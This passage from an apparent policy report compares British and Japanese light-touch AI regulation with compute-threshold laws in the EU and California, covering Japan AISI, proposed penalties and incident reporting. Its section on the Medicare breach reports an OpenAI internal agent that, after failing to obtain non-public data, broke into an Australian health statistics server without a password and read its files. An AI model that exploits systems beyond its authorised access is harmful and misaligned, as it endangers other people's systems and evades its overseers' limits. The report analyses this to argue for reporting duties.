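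Existing law was another reason for restraint. The study group pointed to cases in which people had used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, write a computer virus and invent women for a romance scam. Existing offences, such as defamation and fraud, covered the acts in each case. The group wanted ministries to use the laws they had and add new ones only where those fell short.

This approach covers frontier risks less well. The group's table of risks lists relevant laws, such as copyright law for copied drawings and product liability law for faulty self-driving cars, but it lists none for the risk that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence. The group also left the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction to the security ministries and asked them to consider what more they should do. It therefore found gaps in the law for the most serious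 risks but did not propose a way to fill them.

The group also wanted Japanese rules to be compatible with international ones, so that Japanese companies could sell abroad and people in Japan could use foreign services. It said any rules should clearly cover foreign providers, because exempting them would put domestic companies at a disadvantage. Compatibility could have meant binding rules like the EU's AI Act, which was already in force, but Japan's main reference was the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, which it had launched in 2023 as chair of the G7.

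### Doubts about scale

Japan's study group came close to arguing that compute was the wrong thing to measure, which British ministers did not do. It described the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American reporting threshold of 10^26, which President Trump had revoked two weeks earlier. It noted that other countries based rules on a model's scale, such as its training compute, or on its number of users. It wrote that developers had since built highly capable models that did not depend on scale, so Japan needed to study which factors to consider.

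The EU had partly addressed this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. The study group did not discuss this approach in its passage on scale. It also did not reject compute thresholds or suggest another measure.

It also cited the principle of technological neutrality, under which regulators should neither force companies to use a particular technology nor favour one over another. The principle does not rule out a compute threshold, which applies to any model trained with enough computation. But a threshold favours methods that need less computation for training, such as having a model work for longer on each answer.

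### The end of the designation proposal

No official paper cited here explains why the government dropped the 2024 proposal to designate developers of large foundation models. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* contrasts the "ambitious regulatory trends" of early 2024 with the interim report's "markedly more cautious stance", but does not establish the motive for the change.

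The government knew about the idea. Of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai sat on the study group and Atsushi Okada on the AI Strategy Council. Masaki Taira, who had led the party's project team, was digital minister when the two bodies met to adopt the interim report. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he told them that Japan's aim of becoming the world's most AI-friendly country was unshakeable. The project team had used the same slogan in the subtitle of its April 2024 white paper, when penalties were still under discussion, so repeating it was not a sudden turn against regulation.

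The study group's reasoning suggests why designation was dropped. The draft would have selected developers by the scale and purpose of their models, but the group doubted that scale was still a good criterion. It wanted the government to find out how companies were developing and using AI before deciding which models needed rules. It also thought penalties required a precise definition of who was covered, and the drafters had not settled on one. They had little time to do so, because Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials in December 2024 to present legislation promptly, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

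American policy may also have mattered, since the draft's seven duties came from commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration. Trump's election victory in November could have contributed to the change, but his revocation of Biden's order came too late to explain it. By 26 December, almost a month before the revocation, the panel had already settled on a law to secure developers' cooperation. The study group also heard from Google and the Japanese arms of Microsoft and Meta in September, but there is no evidence here that they asked it to drop designation.

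The public consultation does not explain the change either, because it began after the panel had published its draft. According to the secretariat's summary, 1,868 individuals submitted 4,217 comments and 38 organisations submitted 340, for a total of 4,557.

### Guidelines and the Hiroshima code

Since December 2025, the government has relied on two main documents under the Act. The guidelines of 19 December recommend precautions to companies, and the Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved four days later, directs the work of ministries. Although the Act has no penalties, One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies that they still need to act, because the guidelines have become the working standard of conduct. Japanese businesses can also write the guidelines into contracts with suppliers, but a foreign developer whose product is in high demand has less reason to follow them.

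The more specific standard for frontier developers is the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 adopted in 2023. It applies to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems" and has no compute threshold. Each developer effectively decides whether its systems are advanced enough to be covered. Developers are supposed to identify and reduce risks before and after release, partly through independent external testing, and to publish their systems' abilities and limits.

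The G7 discussed how to monitor compliance under Italy's presidency in 2024, and the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer standard questions about how they assess risks, secure their systems and report problems, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes it much easier for outsiders to compare what companies claim to do than when each company chose its own format. But the OECD does not test the models, and a company can stop reporting without penalty.

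The process has done more to spread common principles than to check whether anyone follows them. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had endorsed it through a "Friends Group". On 9 November 2026, at an online meeting on AI security hosted by France, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi still called it a common foundation for governing AI. According to ASCII.jp, she warned that frontier AI created new security problems, including loss of control, and said Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act. Yet Japan did not join the document on AI safety measures issued after the meeting. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

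### Japan AISI

Japan AISI opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. J-AISI (2025), the institute's own overview, traces the institute's origins to the Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley summit. The institute's main job is to develop and promote methods for evaluating AI safety. Its director, Akiko Murakami, was deputy chair of the study group that wrote the interim report.

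In its first year, the institute mostly helped others test AI. Its report on 2024 lists a guide to evaluating safety, a guide to red teaming and a comparison of Japanese and American guidance. It also joined a red-teaming challenge in Singapore and the new international network of AI safety institutes. This work suits a country where many companies adopt AI but few build frontier models, since a bank, for example, can use a testing guide on any AI product it buys. But the government cannot learn from a guide what an unreleased American model can do.

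In an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, the ruling LDP's subcommittee on AI called for drastically strengthening Japan AISI, with Britain's AISI as the benchmark. It wanted developers worldwide to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. Japan AISI would rely on other public bodies and private organisations at first, then build up its own technical staff and equipment. The subcommittee also wanted the institute to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers and improve its ability to test for cyberattacks.

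According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, the first Basic Plan included strengthening the institute so that it could carry out technical evaluations. A government working group met three times in February and March 2026 to discuss how to do this, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June the government published a revised plan with Mythos and similar models in mind, Jiji Press reported in Japanese. In the plan, the government warned of a growing danger from cyberattacks using AI and promised to work more closely with foreign governments and developers.

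Under the revised plan, Japan AISI would evaluate the cyber abilities of AI models and seek access to the latest models, according to the Korean newspaper Asia Today. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix weaknesses quickly. That would be useful even if Japan could not influence a model's release.

No source cited here records Japan AISI testing a frontier model before release. Both the LDP's proposal and the June plan treated such access as something Japan had yet to obtain. In July, Kanishka Narayan claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. If he was right, Japan lacked this access, although he had an interest in making the claim.

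American restrictions would have made access even harder. The US order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, so Japanese testers could not lawfully have used Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while it was in force. The director of Britain's AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released. If that is correct, Japan AISI did not have it either.

### Asking companies to cooperate

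The government has also asked AI companies directly to change their products. In October 2025, after people used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to make clips resembling well-known anime characters, the Cabinet Office asked the company not to infringe copyright. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over the use of their characters, so it is hard to tell what effect the request had.

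In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to prevent its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people without their consent. X announced restrictions on such images that month, but several governments were pressuring it at the same time, so Japan's request may have helped but deserves little of the credit.

Both requests concerned products the public was already using, and the harm was visible to anyone with a social media account. In such cases, publicity gives a government some influence. Publicity would be much less useful against a developer that had found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, because officials would have to learn about the problem before they could ask the company to fix it.

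In an official draft of November 2026, the government acknowledged that some providers had not cooperated with investigations, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which relies partly on the website Startup Fortune. Infobae does not name the providers or describe what officials had asked of them, so it is unclear how serious their failure to cooperate was. But the study group had reserved legal regulation for cases where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work, and the government could now argue that these cases meet that condition.

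### The penalties proposed in November 2026

In October 2026 the government set up an expert working group to study stronger controls on AI. At its second meeting, on 11 November, the group considered a draft that would require companies to take safety measures if their AI exceeded a certain level of performance, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Under the draft, the government could demand reports, recommend changes and issue orders backed by penalties.

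The telecoms company NTT and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views at the closed meeting, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS, which cites the newspaper Mainichi. Officials wanted a way to deal with companies that refused to correct a serious danger, such as a system going out of control or helping terrorists attack computer networks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover ordinary AI.

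A week later, the working group produced an outline that limited penalties to companies that ignored an order or a demand for a report, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. A government strategy panel then presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. In *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, Jiji Press linked the bill to a rise in cyberattacks using AI and reported that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

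Infobae reports that the rules would cover a service only if it had high performance, possibly measured by training compute, and enough users in Japan to pose a risk to society. The draft sets no figure for either condition. *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, also reports that the rules would cover providers whose user numbers exceed a set level.

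The government was therefore considering a compute threshold less than two years after its study group had doubted the value of measuring scale. That objection would still apply, but the government could use compute alongside tests of ability, or keep the threshold in guidelines that it can change quickly. Infobae reports that the draft leaves technical details to guidelines, but does not specify whether those details would include the threshold.

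The test based on users would create a different gap by excluding services with no intended users in Japan and no other connection to the country. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and supply it only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, without coming under the Japanese rules. The rules would also not cover a model that a foreign company used only in its own research.

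Providers that met both conditions would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report serious harm, or a specific risk of it, to the government. The draft does not set a reporting deadline but refers to California's 15 days and the 72 hours required in New York and Illinois. Infobae, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that providers would also have to check the identity or other characteristics of people using AI with strong hacking abilities.

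The duty to block dangerous answers would go beyond the American state laws, which mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents. But enforcement would be fairly gentle. The government would first recommend a correction, and could order one if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. A company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order or refused a demand for a report. According to VOV, Akihisa Shiozaki, the vice-minister responsible for AI, stressed that the purpose was to let the authorities obtain enough information when necessary or urgent.

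The possible fines are small. Nikkei reported a maximum of 100 million yen (about $627,000), although the official draft gives no amount. That is about 0.13% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. Even if a company could easily pay the fine, an order might still influence it, because the order would put it plainly in breach of Japanese law and Japanese customers would notice.

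The government has not decided whether to seek a power to inspect companies' premises, but the draft calls for limits on any such power and protection for trade secrets. Japan AISI might carry out technical investigations, but companies' reported duties do not include giving it models before release. The amendment could therefore get the government answers about a dangerous service, but not the early access to models that the LDP wanted.

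Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that it would remain the general rule, with compulsion reserved for a few powerful services, in line with the interim report's principle. Critics can reply that the 2024 draft took the same approach, and that the government could have had these powers before companies started ignoring its inquiries. The government still has to set the performance and user thresholds and the size of the fine. It plans to consult the public and submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027.

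## What did the two governments give up?

Neither Britain nor Japan requires a developer to tell the government that it has trained a frontier model, explain how it will manage the risks, or report what goes wrong. Officials can ask for all of this, and developers often agree. By relying on requests, the two governments have spared companies some work and avoided setting a compute threshold that might soon be outdated. How much they gave up depends on what threshold laws provide, which is quite a lot in the EU and much less in California.

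### Two models in four jurisdictions

Suppose two companies each have one model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, and both sell their products in all four places. The smaller model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the larger one took 3 × 10^26. The table leaves out general laws, such as those on data protection and fraud, which apply to both companies everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | Duties for the 3.6 × 10^25 model | Duties for the 3 × 10^26 model |
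|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft; meet the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models | The same |
| California | None under SB 53 | Publish a transparency report and a risk framework; report critical safety incidents; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
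| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models; AISI may ask to test it | The same |
| Japan | Endeavour to make active use of AI; cooperate with government measures | The same |

EU law treats the two models alike, although one took eight times as much compute to train as the other. The smaller model is about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which was released in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it performs no better than that model, it is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and its provider can argue that it does not belong in the class. Britain and Japan don't require the company to make that argument, and they probably lose little safety as a result. But if better training methods had made the smaller model as capable as the larger one, SB 53 would not cover it either.

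The company with the larger model has to prepare most of the useful documents for the EU and California anyway. The British and Japanese governments can read whatever it publishes, but they have no right to see the rest.

### What the EU and California can insist on

With a threshold, officials learn that a large model exists. In the EU the public gets some notice too, because Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Britain and Japan depend on announcements, press reports and what developers choose to tell them. They lose almost nothing by this when OpenAI or Google launches a product, because the company advertises it. They lose more when a company keeps a model for its own use, or when officials have never heard of the developer. The Tony Blair Institute wrote in 2024 that the British government lacked the tools to identify,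 assess and manage public-safety risks from frontier AI. AISI has since supplied much of what was missing, but only for models it knows about.

After notification, the EU can demand information and then act on it, as the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* describe. The Commission can first request documents from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. It can bring in independent experts and ask for access through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or by other means, including source code. The request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.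 A provider can offer its own commitments first, and the Commission can make them binding.

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that fails to publish its framework, report an incident or follow its own plan, but it does not let officials test a model or stop its release. Compared with California, Britain has given up rights to information but does more testing. Japan has given up the same rights and, on the evidence so far, does no comparable testing of unreleased models.

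RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, compares the EU's published rules on access with an American executive order of June 2026. Under the order, developers voluntarily give the US government early access to "covered models", which are defined by a classified threshold that outsiders cannot check or challenge. The commentary criticises the EU's code of practice for asking for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. It also describes developers as reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which gives some support to the British argument that companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them. A British tester may well have seen more of a particular model than a European official has. However, the EU can fine a company that withdraws access, whereas AISI could only negotiate when it lost access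 in September.

The public in Britain and Japan can read much of what Californians can about developers' safety plans. The unpublished material that the EU receives is more detailed. Developers may sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must give the AI Office a full report on each model by the time it goes on sale, though the office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months, and it must do so before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the original safety case. It publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still binds it.

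Legal certainty is harder to compare. A British developer clearly has no frontier duties today, but it cannot know whether a future law would cover the model it plans to train next year, because Labour has more than once changed its description of what the law would target. *Japan's New AI Act*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, makes a similar point about Japan, where businesses gain discretion but may interpret the principles inconsistently and be unsure what compliance means. A FLOP threshold would let a company work out before training whether its model is covered, although the EU's power to designate smaller models leaves some doubt.

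### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows the value of a duty to report incidents, and where a threshold law would have been inadequate. Australia had no law on frontier AI at the time, so its government was in much the same position as Britain's and Japan's.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read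 parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team searched billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for public tip-offs. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

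OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, a total delay of 83 days. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. If Australia had had the same deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, and the government would have learned of the flaw 24 days sooner. During those 24 days, the agency could not fix the flaw because it did not know about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

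The deadline would also have dealt with OpenAI's explanation, because the code does not require a company to finish investigating before it reports. The company sends an initial report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion, and notes what it does not yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final version within 60 days after that.

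But a reporting rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because the deadline starts only when someone knows there is something to report. Requiring the victim to report would not have helped either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The 24-hour reporting rule in Britain's cyber bill has the same weakness if it applies to hospitals and power companies, which cannot report an intrusion they have missed.

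Two laws with compute thresholds were already in force when OpenAI found the breach, but the Australian government did not learn of it through either one. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent reads the settings of a statistics server probably does not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

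The EU code is a closer fit because it covers cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's life, so an internal test is not obviously exempt. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was not "serious", or that a breach of an Australian server was outside the EU's concern. And reports under the code go to the AI Office and European national authorities. No public account cited here shows whether OpenAI filed a report.

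A foreign threshold would not have changed the outcome for Australia, but a domestic reporting duty probably would have, by about three weeks. That duty would not have needed a compute threshold. A law could require any company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's system to tell the owner and the government within five days.

Such a law would also need to name somebody to receive the report. Staff at the Australian agency found OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw four days later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

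Australia has decided to make AI breach reporting mandatory. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify governments and would welcome a law requiring them to, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support could weaken once the law is drafted, but their evidence makes it harder for British or Japanese ministers to argue that a reporting duty would damage relations with the leading companies.

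### A missing duty or a missing trigger?

Britain and Japan lack both a binding duty on frontier developers and a defined trigger for one. Most of what they have given up comes from the missing duty. If each country adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and changed nothing else, the threshold would trigger no duty in Britain, and in Japan the developer of a model above it would have the same general duty to cooperate as every other business.

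Parliament or the Diet could impose the duties without a compute threshold by letting a minister name the companies they apply to. If the minister named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, each would have to announce its new models, give testers access, publish a safety plan and report incidents. Among American developers, this would cover largely the same models as a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would mainly miss models from companies that officials had overlooked.

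DeepSeek is the obvious test of how serious that loss would be. The Chinese company surprised governments and investors in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and few ministers would have put the company on a list beforehand. But a threshold would have missed it too. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that model took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. A minister with a power to designate could at least have added DeepSeek afterwards, though enforcing the duties in China would have been a separate problem.

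Britain already designates companies under competition law. Its competition authority began investigating Google's search business in January 2025 and that October designated Google as having "strategic market status", which lets the authority impose specific rules on the company. That nine-month process would be too slow for designating individual AI models. At the four-month doubling time that AISI reported in spring 2026, models' abilities would more than quadruple before it finished. Designating companies avoids most of this problem, because a company that builds one frontier model usually builds the next, and its duties would carry over.

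Designation also has drawbacks. Under a threshold, companies must calculate their own compute and report when they cross it, whereas under designation officials must know enough to choose. A minister could also use designation to punish a company that has displeased the government, or leave out one that has promised to build a data centre. The EU limits that risk by tying the Commission's designations to published criteria, which include the number of parameters, training compute, benchmark results and the number of business users. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The American order shows how designation could go wrong, since companies and allies cannot inspect a classified threshold.

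A duty is of little use, however, if it doesn't specify whom it applies to. On 10 November, the Australian government announced six duties for frontier developers, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers said they want the duties to apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the announcement gave no threshold for which companies or models count. It described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. That description is enough to start a consultation, but a regulator could not fine anyone based on it, because a company with the tenth-best model could reasonably claim that it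 was not at the cutting edge.

Australia has shown that a government can decide on duties before deciding what triggers them. The duties that the British business committee wants would also need a trigger, but several kinds would work, so the difficulty of choosing a FLOP number does not explain why Britain has no duty.

### What the threshold laws had produced by late 2026

So far, the two governments have mostly given up legal rights, because the threshold laws have led to little visible enforcement. None of the accounts cited here records a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a withdrawn model under the EU's powers by the start of December 2026. This is weak evidence of failure, because the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months and its officials may have been negotiating in private, as the Act encourages them to do before requesting access or other measures.

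The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its rules on general-purpose models. A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would have little effect on a large developer apart from the publicity.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the accounts cited here record no penalty under it either. California has also not published a count of the incidents companies have reported to it. Its Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

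The laws may have changed what companies do even without fines, since companies can obey a law before anyone enforces it. Their effect is hard to isolate because several leading developers had already published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments before SB 53 passed. A reasonable guess is that the laws have made these documents more regular and harder to abandon, but nobody has yet shown that the laws have made a particular model safer.

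### What the two governments saved

Britain and Japan have no statutory compute threshold to correct when the technology changes. Bird & Bird recall that ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and forced legislators to add a category for general-purpose models. Guidelines are easier to rewrite than a statute, but a threshold set by regulations would be too, so this argument is about where to put a threshold rather than whether to have one.

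Without a threshold, companies also have no reason to keep a training run just below one. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid SB 53 by cutting it to 9.9 × 10^25, about 6% less, probably with little effect on the finished model. The company with the 3 × 10^26 model would have to cut its compute by two-thirds, which a developer competing for the lead is unlikely to do. Avoidance is therefore mainly a problem with models close to the threshold and with those that get their abilities from something other than a large training run.

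The savings in compliance costs depend on where else a company sells. A developer that sells only in Britain or Japan saves everything it would have spent on reports, lawyers and outside testers. One that also sells in the EU and California has already paid for most of this, and a British law that accepted the same documents would add little expense. The larger burden would be having to wait for AISI to finish its tests before release, which neither the EU nor California requires in the same form.

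Britain and Japan can also use the documents that developers produce under other jurisdictions' laws. When a Californian developer publishes a risk framework, officials in London and Tokyo can read it the same day, at no cost to their own companies. AISI can compare its own findings with the developer's claims, and Japanese ministries can quote the framework in their guidance.

The arrangement works less well for the information that matters most in an emergency. The full model reports go to the AI Office. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law, and although state officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, the statute does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. Other legislatures also decided what the published documents must cover. If the company with the 3 × 10^26 model discovered that the model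 could disable a payment system used only in Japan, European and Californian reporting rules would not necessarily bring this to the Japanese government's attention. A foreign government can also withdraw its rules without British or Japanese consent, as President Trump did with the American reporting duty.

Ministers in both countries hoped that lighter rules would attract investment. Bird & Bird identify international competitiveness as a key motive for Japan's Act, and note that the country's digital trade deficit reached a record 6.6 trillion yen in 2024. None of the evidence cited here shows that the absence of a compute threshold brought any investment to either country. Microsoft promised in September 2025 to spend $30 billion in Britain over four years. But President Macron had announced €109 billion of AI investment in France in February 2025, when the EU's threshold was already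 law, and most of the leading developers are in California, which also has a threshold. Such announcements are poor evidence either way, because companies choose sites for their electricity, land, customers and tax treatment as well as their regulation.

There is also reason to expect the effect to be small, because the EU's duties apply to any provider that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A company that still wants European customers cannot escape those duties by building its data centre in Britain. A British duty that worked the same way would give developers no reason to move their computers abroad, but a duty that began during training and applied only to work in Britain might encourage them to move.

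The closest thing to evidence that Britain benefited from lighter rules is GovAI's research on delayed and withheld releases. It found that the share of releases delayed or withheld was four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, which suggests that British customers get some models sooner. If the AI Act caused the whole gap, Britain's lighter rules would have spared it a delay or a missing product in about one release in 25. The Act probably caused only part of the gap, because the EU also has stricter competition rules for large technology platforms. The compute threshold's effect is probably smaller still, because it is only one part of the Act.
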